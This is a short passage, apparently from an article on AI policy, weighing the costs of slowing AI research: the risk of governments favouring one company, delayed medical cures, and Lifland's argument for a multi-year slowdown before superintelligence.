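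Governments could also abuse powers over AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

Slowing AI progress could also mean that more people die waiting for cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. A 60-day wait might postpone these cures by about four months, but it would also give people four more months to prepare. The many years of slowdown that Lifland wants would postpone them far longer. The case for such a long slowdown depends on his view that another year or two of safety research would not be enough to make superintelligence safe, even with AI's help.
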